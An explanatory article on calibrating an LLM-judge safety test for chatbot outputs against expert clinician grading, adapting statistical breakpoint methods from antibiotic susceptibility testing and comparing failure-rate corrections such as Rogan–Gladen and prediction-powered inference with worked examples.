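# Calibrating a cheap automated safety test against expert grading and setting its pass thresholds

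## The two tests, their thresholds and the origin of the method

Developers of AI systems test a model's safety by collecting many of its outputs and grading how harmful each one is. In expert grading, qualified people read each output and assign a grade. When the outputs are chatbot replies to users in distress, the graders are usually clinicians. In the cheap automated test, a program grades the outputs instead. The program is usually a second language model, called an LLM judge or simply a judge, that reads each output alongside a written rubric and returns a score. Calibration means working out which judge scores correspond to which expert verdicts, so that the developer can sort new outputs into pass, borderline and fail from the judge's score alone. The two scores that separate these categories are the judge's thresholds.

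A statistical method for finding such thresholds already exists in medical microbiology, where laboratories calibrate a cheap test of antibiotics against a slower, more expensive one.

### Why the judge needs thresholds of its own

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) explains that it uses LLM judges because human annotation is costly and hard to scale. In recent mental-health evaluations, judges have graded far more outputs than clinicians have. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, had a judge mark 32,555 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers as pass, partial or fail on up to 22 safety criteria. Clinicians rated 30 conversations to calibrate it. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, collected more than 82,000 judge ratings of single chatbot replies,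 on scales from 1 to 10, and 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. The calibration set consists of the outputs that have both a judge score and at least one expert grade, and it is the developer's only source of information about the judge's thresholds.

Expert grading is not error-free. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. In the data of Weilnhammer and colleagues, two clinicians' ratings of the same item correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's ratings and the judge's correlated at 0.49. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a developer treats the expert's label as the truth, the judge's estimated error rates describe its agreement with the expert rather than its correctness.

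An output's true severity is the average grade it would get if a large number of experts graded it independently on a scale that allowed fractions. Nobody observes this average directly, and individual grades scatter around it. This scatter is noise, the part of a score that changes when someone scores the same output again independently. Rounding also loses information, since an expert who would place an output at 4.4 has to write down 4. A judge's scores contain rounding and noise too, because many judges return different scores on different runs. A judge may also misread a particular output in the same direction every time, for instance because a polite tone lowers its score. Running the judge again does not average away this persistent judge error.

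Near a threshold, a small error can change an output's category. A false pass is an output that should fail but that the test passes, so the developer misses harmful behaviour. A false fail is an output that should pass but that the test fails, so people try to repair something that works.

The judge's scale does not correspond to the experts' scale in any fixed way, so the experts' cut-offs do not carry over. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM scored the severity of 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, while two experts labelled them harmful or not harmful. To compare the two, the paper counted every score of 2 or more as harmful and found agreement of 77.9–86.8%. A cut-off of 3 could have produced quite different figures. It is also unsafe to rely on the judge's own pass mark. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026),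 the main judge called 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while the majority of clinicians called 6.7% unsafe.

### The antibiotic problem

When a patient arrives with an unknown infection, a laboratory grows the bacteria and tests which drugs stop them. It reports the bacteria as susceptible to a drug if treatment will probably succeed, resistant if it will probably fail, and intermediate if the case is doubtful. *Disk Diffusion Breakpoint Determination Using a Bayesian Nonparametric Variation* (DePalma, 2013) describes the two tests in common use.

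The dilution test is the reference. A technician fills a row of small wells with broth, bacteria and the drug, doubling the drug concentration from one well to the next (for example, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 micrograms per millilitre). After a night of incubation, the wells with too little drug are cloudy with growth. The lowest concentration that leaves a well clear is the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. Laboratories report it on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so each doubling equals one unit. The procedure always rounds up to the next whole unit. If the true value is 0.6, bacteria still grow in the well at 0, and the technician records 1.

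For the disk test, the technician spreads the bacteria over a dish and places a small disk containing the drug on top. The drug thins as it seeps outward, so bacteria fail to grow only within a certain distance of the disk. The result is the diameter of this clear zone in millimetres, and a wide zone means the drug works well. Hospitals prefer this test because it costs less, takes less laboratory space and gives faster results. According to *Detecting antibiotic resistance*, its main limitation is that it does not give an inhibitory concentration.

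Agencies can set cut-offs for the dilution test from what they know about how a drug moves through the body and what concentrations a patient can tolerate. They can't do this directly for the disk test, because it measures a diameter in millimetres, not a concentration. The zone shrinks as the true inhibitory concentration rises, but no formula converts one into the other, and the shape of the curve differs between combinations of drug and organism. Microbiologists therefore run both tests on a large collection of strains and derive the disk test's cut-offs from the dilution test's. For the drug levofloxacin against a group of *Burkholderia* bacteria, the dilution cut-offs were 2 or less for susceptible, 4 for intermediate and 8 or more for resistant, but there were no published disk cut-offs. *Evaluation of antimicrobial susceptibility testing methods for Burkholderia cepacia complex isolates*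 used a program called dBETS to calculate them from paired results for 203 isolates: 19 mm or more for susceptible, 17–18 mm for intermediate and 16 mm or less for resistant.

Both tests are noisy, and laboratories know how noisy because they have repeated the tests many times for quality control. In *Bayesian monotonic errors-in-variables models with applications to pathogen susceptibility testing*, DePalma and Craig (2018) use standard deviations of 0.707 doubling steps for the dilution test and 2.121 mm for the disk test.

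### From Craig to DePalma and Craig

For decades laboratories chose disk cut-offs by counting. They tried many pairs of cut-offs on the same collection of strains and looked for the pair that produced the fewest disagreements between the tests. In 2000 the statistician Bruce Craig proposed to model where the disagreements come from. His is an errors-in-variables model, a regression in which the predictor (here the dilution result) itself contains measurement error. It has three parts:

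- the noise and rounding of each test;
- the curve that links a strain's true inhibitory concentration to its true zone diameter;
- the spread of true concentrations across strains.

From these, one can compute a classification probability, which is the probability that a test puts a strain with a given true concentration into a given category. Craig's procedure searches for disk cut-offs at which the disk test classifies strains correctly about as often as the dilution test does. It penalizes the disk test for being correct less often but gives no credit for being correct more often.

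Craig assumed that the curve was logistic, a type of S-shape. In 2008, Qi's *Nonparametric calibration of two common susceptibility tests using interval-censored data* dropped that assumption and estimated the shape from the data. In simulations, Qi's method did about as well as Craig's when the true curve was logistic, and it still performed well when the curve was not logistic, while Craig's gave biased cut-offs. However, Qi estimated the spread of concentrations before the curve, which ignores what the zone diameters reveal about the spread. DePalma and Craig estimate both together in a Bayesian model that produces a probability distribution over possible pairs of cut-offs, so a committee can see how strongly the data support any one pair. They also state that they no longer treat the dilution test as the gold standard.

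Laboratories were slow to adopt the model, mainly because they lacked software for it, so DePalma and Craig developed dBETS. Simner, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute M45 antimicrobial susceptibility testing methods*, report that a standards committee used dBETS, together with the older counting method, to set disk cut-offs for a group of *Pseudomonas* species. Because dBETS offers the counting method as well as the models, this is stronger evidence that the software is used in practice than that the model is.

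### How the antibiotic problem maps onto the AI problem

Qi suggested that the same techniques could be used for other errors-in-variables problems. An AI developer with a judge and a panel of experts has a problem of very similar form.

| Antibiotic testing | AI safety testing |
|---|---|
| A strain of bacteria, tested against one drug | An output of the model under test |
| Dilution test | Expert grading |
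| True inhibitory concentration | True severity |
| Disk test and its zone diameter | Judge and its score |
| Curve from concentration to diameter (falling) | Curve from severity to expected judge score (rising) |
| Susceptible, intermediate, resistant | Pass, borderline, fail |
| False susceptible result | False pass |
| False resistant result | False fail |
| Strains tested both ways | Calibration set |

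The direction of the curve makes no difference to the method, but other mismatches do, and the largest concerns the reference. An inhibitory concentration is a physical quantity, whereas true severity is an average over graders, so it depends on whom the developer recruits and the rubric they use. If the whole panel shares a blind spot, true severity will include it, and calibrating the judge against that panel will reproduce it in the judge. The reference cut-offs also differ in origin, because people have to decide where a fail begins, while pharmacology constrains where resistance begins.

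A developer with a new rubric and a new panel also has to measure grader noise from scratch, whereas microbiologists can draw on years of quality-control data.

The curve needs the most care. In the antibiotic model, every strain's true diameter lies exactly on the curve, so two strains with the same inhibitory concentration have the same true diameter. A judge reads text that varies in length, tone and vocabulary as well as severity, so two equally severe outputs can have different expected scores. This is the persistent judge error described above, and the antibiotic model has no term for it. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true value is fixed, the error of one test carries no information about the error of the other. This assumption is more plausible for a disk and a row of wells than for a judge that learned from human writing and may have picked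 up the experts' mistakes.

Literature searches repeated in December 2026 found no published application of the full model to an AI safety test, though several papers come close. *Skewed Score* (2025) places an automated grader and a human expert on one unobserved scale, divides it into score categories, and estimates the difference between the two graders. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge's score much as Craig treated a test result, as a true quality plus noise that falls into one of several bands. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a separate pattern of errors for each human rater along with the bias of the LLM judge, and *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) examines how strongly the errors of judges and human reference scores are correlated. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge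 Evaluation* (2026) frames judging as a measurement-error problem but treats the human label as the truth. The searches found no work that combines noisy experts, a noisy judge and a monotone curve to choose pass, borderline and fail thresholds. The evidence that the full method works comes from antibiotics, and its use on judges is an inference from the similarity of the two problems.

### A running example

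The later steps use an invented example in which experts grade the severity of a chatbot's outputs from 1 to 7, rounding to the nearest whole grade. Grades 1 and 2 are a pass, 3 and 4 borderline, and 5 to 7 a fail. Because grades are rounded, the boundaries in true severity lie halfway between grades, at 2.5 and 4.5. Grader noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 grades.

The judge scores the same outputs from 0 to 100. Its expected score is 12 times the true severity, and its noise has a standard deviation of 9 points. True severity across outputs has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. True severity and the noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves).

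| Category | Expert grades | True severity | Expected judge score | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1–2 | below 2.5 | below 30 | 33.8% |
| Borderline | 3–4 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 30 to 54 | 55.6% |
| Fail | 5–7 | above 4.5 | above 54 | 10.6% |

In a real project, the developer would know the first three columns, because the boundaries in true severity follow from the experts' cut-offs and their rounding. The developer would have to estimate the expected judge scores and the shares of outputs from the calibration set. Simply stretching the experts' scale over the judge's, so that grade 1 becomes 0 and grade 7 becomes 100, would put the boundaries at 25 and 58.3. An output with a true severity of 4.8 is a fail, but its expected judge score is 57.6, so with these boundaries the judge would miss the fail slightly more often than not.

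Thresholds of 30 and 54 are a better first guess, though other values may still work better because of noise and the uneven spread of severity. With the upper threshold at 54, the judge would score the same output too low for a fail about one time in three. A single expert would grade it below 5 about as often, because the two have similar noise. The judge's noise is 9 points, which at 12 points per grade is 0.75 grades, and one expert's is 0.7 grades.

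## Deciding whether a corrected failure rate is enough

Before setting thresholds, an evaluator has to decide how the judge's scores will be used. Some evaluations need only the share of a model's outputs that fail, which the developer may report at release or compare with a limit. Others need a verdict on each output to decide whether to block it, send it to a clinician or use it to retrain the model.

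Estimating a failure rate does not require new thresholds. An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs in each direction at its current cut-off can calculate a corrected rate without knowing which outputs the judge got wrong. Several methods do this, and all are simpler than an errors-in-variables model.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose that the judge flags each output it considers a fail, that borderline outputs count as passes, and that the expert's verdict is the truth. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a failing output. Specificity is the probability that it leaves a passing output unflagged. The flags are then a mixture of caught failures and false fails:

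observed rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × failure rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the failure rate gives the correction:

failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, experts grade 200 randomly chosen outputs. They mark 20 as failures, and the judge flags 16 of those, so its sensitivity is 0.80. They pass the other 180, and the judge flags 9 of those, so its specificity is 0.95. The judge then scores 10,000 further outputs and flags 12% of them. The corrected failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%.

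The raw rate was too high because passing outputs far outnumber failing ones, so even a 5% error rate on them produces many false fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates in the example, the judge overstates true failure rates below 20% and understates those above it.

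The correction is still necessary when the judge and experts agree at a high rate. In the example, they agree on 187 of 200 outputs, or 93.5%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, at this level of agreement, the raw failure rate can be 6.5 percentage points too high or too low.

The denominator of the correction, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates failing outputs from passing ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other figures. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction then becomes unstable, and cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. The formula can also return a negative rate, which would happen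 in the example if the judge flagged fewer than 5% of outputs.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for all three. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, with 200 expert labels each time, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's raw rate almost never did, except at a few of the true rates.

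Extra judge scores reduce only the uncertainty in the observed rate. In the example, the usual large-sample formula gives a margin of 4.5 percentage points either way. An unlimited number of judge scores would reduce it only to 4.4, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades.

To check whether the failure rate is below a limit, the evaluator can use a hypothesis test instead of the interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates on a small labelled set and builds them into a test that controls type I error, the probability of rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true.

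### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the same bias without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's rate is from the experts' rate on the outputs that both have graded, and subtracts that difference. With the numbers above, the steps are:

1. The judge flags 12.0% of the 10,000 outputs that no expert has seen.
2. On the 200 graded outputs, the judge flags 25 (12.5%) and the experts fail 20 (10.0%), so the judge's rate is 2.5 points too high.
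3. Subtracting 2.5 points from 12.0% gives an estimated failure rate of 9.5%.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. It is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, as long as the experts grade a random sample of all the outputs. But if the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with the experts', the estimate can be less precise than one based on the expert grades alone.

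PPI++, a tuned version, addresses this with a weight. It starts from the experts' failure rate, 10.0% in the example, and adds the weight times the difference between the judge's rate on the large set and its rate on the graded set. With a weight of 0 the judge has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best weight in the example is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 9.7%.

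| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.3% | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5% | ±3.6 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 9.7% | ±3.1 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this ordering of the three corrections holds generally when samples are large and the calibration set is drawn at random from the same population. Prediction-powered inference then never has a higher variance than Rogan–Gladen, and their variances are equal only if the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned version has the lowest possible variance.

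Experts failed 16 of the 25 outputs that the judge flagged (64%) and 4 of the 175 that it did not (2.3%). It is therefore most informative to count a flag as 0.64 of a failure and a missing flag as 0.023. Ordinary prediction-powered inference counts them as 1 and 0, then corrects the average. The tuned version estimates the difference between 0.64 and 0.023 from the data and uses it as the weight, with a small adjustment for sample size.

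The paper also tested the methods on human votes comparing pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate, which can only range from 0 to 1, were 0.76–0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35–0.44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 0.27–0.30 with the tuned version. The 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would have given an interval no wider than about 0.26 on their own, so the automated judges added very little.

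Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the graded outputs only to estimate the judge's error rates, not how often outputs fail. This helps when the calibration set has a different failure rate from the outputs under evaluation. Suppose the evaluator had deliberately collected 100 failing and 100 passing outputs, and the judge flagged 80 of the failing ones and 5 of the passing ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so Rogan–Gladen still gives 9.3%. But the judge flagged 42.5% of this set when 50% failed, so prediction-powered inference would add the 7.5-point difference to the judge's 12% and give 19.5%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen likewise stayed unbiased when the two failure rates differed, while prediction-powered inference did not.

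The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. These rates can change from one evaluated model to the next, and Fiedler found that such changes can reverse the sign of a comparison.

### When to spend the expert grades directly

An evaluator who can afford 200 expert grades could simply report the share of fails among them. Lee and colleagues work out when calibrating a judge and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction does better, assuming that judge scores cost nothing. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must exceed about 85% even when half the outputs fail, which is the most favourable case. The requirement rises to about 93% at a failure rate of 10% and about 99% at 1%, so the correction helps least when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety testing.

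Few judges have met the condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models check each other's answers to exam questions. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and answering model on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking.

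These comparisons all concern Rogan–Gladen. The tuned form of prediction-powered inference is safer, because with enough grades it does at least as well as using the expert grades alone. With few grades it can do worse, since the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. Mani and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, it improves on the expert grades alone only if the correlation between judge and expert exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of grades. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 grades and 0.07 for 200. They also found that computing the weight from all the grades at once, as is common, tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

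In the example, the tuned method makes 200 grades as informative as about 366. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased correction can do better than double the effective number of grades, however many outputs the judge scores. In safety testing, this limit applies to any judge that is wrong at least as often as the model's outputs fail. For a model that fails 1% of the time, a judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time to avoid it.

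*The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, reached a similar conclusion after adding up to 5,000 judge labels to 200 human ones. Because the judge had a high false-positive rate, the extra labels could not replace even a modest amount of human annotation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels needed for a given precision, and maintains that expert ratings remain the standard in safety and mental-health evaluation.

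### Bounding the judge's error rates

When expert grades are scarce, the estimated sensitivity and specificity can be implausible by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by restricting both estimates to a plausible range.

Their method is a form of maximum likelihood. An algorithm adjusts the failure rate, the sensitivity and the false-fail rate (1 minus specificity) together until they make six observed counts as probable as possible. Four of the counts come from the graded outputs, one for each combination of expert and judge verdict. The other two are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs in the large ungraded set. Without restrictions, the method has the same large-sample precision as tuned prediction-powered inference.

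The restriction comes from the graded outputs. The method starts by treating every sensitivity between 0 and 1 as equally likely, updates on the judge's catches and misses, and keeps the central 75% of the resulting distribution. If the judge caught 16 of 20 failures, the sensitivity has to stay between about 0.67 and 0.87. The range narrows as more outputs are graded. The range for the false-fail rate is calculated the same way.

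Restricting the error rates to a range introduces some bias if the true value lies outside it. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias does not shrink with more data, so the restriction helps most in small samples. At a failure rate of 10%, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-fail rate causes nine times as much bias as the same error in the assumed sensitivity. An evaluator of a mostly safe model should therefore take particular care to estimate the false-fail rate accurately.

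On SafeRLHF, a dataset of unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best alternatives, roughly what 10% more expert grades would achieve. A version that grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group reduced it by more than 30% when grades were scarce. The method handles only two categories, and its theory does not cover the evaluator's use of the same grades both to set the ranges and to fit the model.

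### When the experts are wrong too

Most of these methods assume that human graders are correct, which is often untrue in safety evaluations. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth and leave disagreement between people to future work, and Shen and colleagues call the expert an oracle.

In the running example, 10.6% of outputs truly fail. Far more outputs lie just below the fail boundary than just above it, so noise pushes more of them up across it than down. A single expert would grade 14.0% of outputs as fails, and the judge, with its threshold at 54, would flag 14.5%. Given enough grades, each correction described so far would turn 14.5% into 14.0% rather than 10.6%, because it estimates the share of outputs that experts would grade as fails.

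Expert errors also distort the judge's estimated sensitivity, which is measured against their verdicts. Suppose that 10% of outputs truly fail, and that the judge flags 90% of those and 4% of the rest. Suppose also that the experts correctly fail 90% of the true failures but wrongly fail 5% of the passing outputs. The experts then fail 13.5% of all outputs, and a third of those verdicts are wrong. The judge flags only 61% of the outputs that the experts fail, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.61 when it is actually 0.90.

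If the experts' error rates are known, the evaluator can undo this. Let A be the share of all outputs that truly fail and that the judge flags, and B the share that truly pass and that the judge flags. The calibration set shows how many flagged outputs the experts failed and how many they passed:

flagged and failed by experts = 0.90 × A + 0.05 × B

flagged but passed by experts = 0.10 × A + 0.95 × B

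*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* writes the four numbers as a matrix and inverts it, which is the same as solving the two equations. In the example, the left-hand sides are 8.28% and 4.32%, so A is 9.0% and B is 3.6%. Applying Rogan–Gladen to the experts' grades gives a true failure rate of (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%. Dividing A by 10% and B by 90% recovers the judge's real sensitivity of 0.90 and false-fail rate of 4%.

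The correction assumes that the judge's errors and the experts' errors are independent given an output's correct grade, so it will be inaccurate if both tend to misread the same outputs. It also needs a separate estimate of the experts' error rates, for example from outputs whose correct grades a panel has settled. One grade per output from experts of unknown reliability is generally not enough to determine the true failure rate.

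### What a corrected rate leaves open

None of these corrections changes the verdict on any individual output. In the first example, a corrected rate of 9.3% means that about 450 of the judge's 1,200 flags are false and about 190 failures remain unflagged. An evaluator who has to act on individual outputs needs to choose the cut-off with these errors in mind.

A corrected failure rate with only two categories also has no place for borderline responses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters sorted 240 responses to attempted attacks into safe, ambiguous and harmful. After they settled their disagreements, only 132 responses had a clear label that could be compared with a yes-or-no judge's. The audit deliberately included many responses on which judges disagreed, so ambiguity is probably less common in ordinary use.

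Lee and colleagues extend Rogan–Gladen to more than two categories by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true category and judge verdict. In a simulation with six categories, the judge put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that actually held 250, and the correction reduced this count to 265. The corrected counts also varied much more from run to run than the raw ones. With three categories, the evaluator has to estimate six separate error rates, some from the few failing outputs in the calibration set.

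Error rates also vary with severity within a category, which a single fixed rate hides. In the running example, with the threshold at 54, the judge flags 55% of outputs with a true severity of 4.6 and 98% of those with a severity of 6. Its sensitivity is an average over mild and severe failures, so it will fall if a new model's failures are mostly mild. An errors-in-variables model uses severity directly, so it can calculate the error rates for any mix of severities.

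| Question | Simpler method | What an errors-in-variables model adds |
|---|---|---|
| What share fails, given a random calibration set? | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Removes grader noise from the estimate |
| What share fails, given a calibration set with extra failures? | Rogan–Gladen | Lets error rates depend on severity |
| What share fails, given very few expert grades? | Constrained maximum likelihood | Can use prior knowledge of the noise and the curve |
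| Is the failure rate below a limit? | The test in *Noisy but Valid* | Gives a probability that it is |
| What share fails if experts err at known rates? | Matrix correction | Derives the experts' error rates from grader noise |
| What share is borderline? | Rogan–Gladen with three categories | Replaces six error rates with one curve and two noise levels |
| Is this output a pass, borderline or a fail? | None of the above | Supplies thresholds and classification probabilities |

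## Setting thresholds by counting disagreements or by regression

An evaluator who needs a verdict on every output can set thresholds without an errors-in-variables model. The evaluator can try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair with the fewest disagreements between judge and experts, or fit a line through the calibration set and read off the judge scores at the experts' boundaries. The evaluator can also convert the judge's scores to the experts' scale and reuse the experts' cut-offs. All of these methods treat the experts' grades as exact, even though they contain noise. In the running example, where the judge's expected score at the fail boundary is 54, they give fail thresholds from 49 to 61.

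### The error-rate bounded method

Microbiologists originally used a regression line to set the disk test's cut-offs. If the results of the two tests correlated strongly enough, they used the zone diameters where the line crossed the dilution cut-offs. In 1974 Metzler and DeHaan pointed out problems with this and proposed counting disagreements instead. They tabulated the disagreements for many disk cut-offs, using half of the strains to choose the cut-offs and the other half to check them. Their proposal became the error-rate bounded method, which DePalma and Craig describe as the typical way to calibrate the disk test.

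Metzler and DeHaan assumed a single dilution cut-off, with no intermediate category. Brunden and colleagues later added a second, so that each strain falls into one cell of a three-by-three table. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- a very major error, when the dilution test gives resistant and the disk test susceptible;
- a major error, when the dilution test gives susceptible and the disk test resistant;
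- a minor error, when exactly one of the tests gives intermediate.

A very major error resembles a false pass, but it is an error only relative to the dilution result, which may itself be wrong.

In the running example, with the judge's thresholds at 30 and 54 and one expert grade per output, on average 1,000 outputs would fall into the table as follows.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: borderline | Judge: fail |
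|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: pass | 249 | 107 (minor) | 3 (major) |
| Expert: borderline | 110 (minor) | 326 | 65 (minor) |
| Expert: fail | 3 (very major) | 60 (minor) | 77 |

The judge and the expert disagree on 348 outputs, even though each threshold is set at exactly the score the judge is expected to give an output on the experts' boundary. Two experts would disagree with each other almost as often, because their grades are about as noisy as the judge's. Most of the disagreements the method counts therefore come from noise.

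The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), an American standards body, limits how often each error may occur. Among strains whose dilution result is intermediate or one doubling step away, it allows fewer than 10% very major errors, 10% major errors and 40% minor errors. Among strains further away, the limits are 2%, 2% and 5%. CLSI split the limits fairly recently, because a single set no longer worked as resistance spread and more strains had results close to the intermediate range, where noise alone causes many disagreements.

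Brunden and colleagues chose the pair of cut-offs with the highest ratio of the disk test's intermediate zone width to the total percentage of errors. DePalma instead chose the pair with the lowest index, a weighted sum of the error rates. Each error's weight is the largest CLSI limit, 40%, divided by the limit for that error. Very major and major errors therefore have a weight of 4 near the intermediate range and 20 far from it, while minor errors have a weight of 1 near the range and 8 far from it.

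DePalma applies this to 600 simulated strains, 196 of them near the intermediate range and 404 far from it. With cut-offs of 20 mm or less for resistant and 25 mm or more for susceptible, the near group has 7 very major and 96 minor errors, the far group has 3 very major and 42 minor errors, and neither has any major errors. The index is

4 × 7/196 + 1 × 96/196 + 20 × 3/404 + 8 × 42/404 = 0.143 + 0.490 + 0.149 + 0.832 = 1.613

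This is the lowest value, but other pairs come close.

| Resistant at or below | Susceptible at or above | Very major | Major | Minor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 25 mm | 10 | 0 | 138 | 1.613 |
| 19 mm | 24 mm | 19 | 0 | 123 | 1.675 |
| 19 mm | 25 mm | 10 | 0 | 142 | 1.721 |
| 21 mm | 26 mm | 6 | 5 | 145 | 1.846 |

The pair 19 and 24 mm has nearly twice as many very major errors as the pair with the lowest index, yet its index is only 4% higher because it has fewer minor errors. Three of its very major errors in the far group come from zones of exactly 24 mm. If those zones had measured 23 mm, the errors would have been minor and the pair's index would have dropped to 1.586, making it the lowest. The disk test's noise has a standard deviation of about 2 mm, so three readings out of 600 could easily have come out 1 mm lower.

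The index also ranks one pair of cut-offs first when no pair is acceptable. In DePalma's comparison, the top-ranked pair produces minor errors for 49% of the near strains, above the limit of 40%, and for 10% of the far strains, above the limit of 5%. Every other pair also exceeds both limits.

### Why counting gives unstable thresholds

Craig showed in 2000 that repeating the procedure for the same drug and organism can give very different cut-offs, because it uses only the observed results and doesn't account for noise. In Qi's simulations, model-based cut-offs were considerably more precise.

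Rounding adds a bias that a larger sample doesn't remove. The dilution test rounds up, whereas the disk test rounds to the nearest millimetre. Counting disagreements treats both results as exact, which typically shifts the cut-offs. A rubric that required graders to choose the higher grade when in doubt would have the same effect on a judge's thresholds.

The error rates also depend on which strains a laboratory collects. As more strains fall near the intermediate range, fewer pairs of cut-offs are likely to satisfy the limits, and possibly none will. Sader, Rhomberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Revised Ceftaroline Disk Diffusion Breakpoints*, deliberately tested a difficult collection of 158 strains, 72% of them close to the cut-offs. Raising the susceptible cut-off from 25 to 26 mm lowered the overall rate of minor errors only from 16.5% to 16.0%. Switching to another manufacturer's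 disks changed the zone diameters by about 2 mm.

Sader and colleagues tested each strain four times, with different disks and growth media. Only one strain was far enough above the intermediate range to count as clearly resistant. With a resistant cut-off of 18 mm instead of 19 mm, two of that strain's four readings became minor errors. Because it was the only clearly resistant strain, the error rate for that group was 50%, ten times the limit.

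Simner and colleagues had similar difficulties with 83 strains. For the drug tobramycin, one minor error among four clearly resistant strains gave a rate of 25%. For ciprofloxacin, 8 of the 14 strains near the intermediate range had minor errors, a rate of 57% against a limit of 40%. The standards committee accepted the tobramycin result because the group was so small, and the ciprofloxacin result because it wanted the same cut-offs as for a closely related species.

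An AI developer would also have to work with small groups. In the running example, 82% of expert grades are within one grade of borderline. Only 3.6% are a 6 or a 7, which is about 7 outputs in a calibration set of 200. One very major error among those 7 is a rate of 14%, so a 2% limit would in practice allow none.

Even with an unlimited calibration set, the thresholds that minimize disagreements, all counted equally, would be about 28 and 61 rather than 30 and 54, because borderline outputs are much more common than failing ones. An expert would fail about 40% of the outputs that score 57 and grade most of the rest borderline, so calling all of them borderline produces fewer disagreements. Moving from 30 and 54 to 28 and 61 lowers the disagreement rate only from 34.8% to 33.5%, but the share of truly failing outputs that the judge classifies as fails drops from 73% to 49%. Weights such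 as DePalma's would change these thresholds, but the right weights can't be determined from the counts.

Laboratories still use the method, partly because it is quick and easy to understand and makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. In 2025 it often appeared alongside dBETS, software that also offers the model-based approach. *Development of disk diffusion susceptibility test methods for Aerococcus spp* (2025) used error-rate bounds to evaluate the disagreements and dBETS to estimate cut-offs. *Evaluation of piperacillin-tazobactam disks using contemporary Enterobacterales isolates* (2025) used dBETS to run the error-rate bounded method, and also considered cut-offs the researchers picked by hand.

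### Regressing the judge's score on the expert grade

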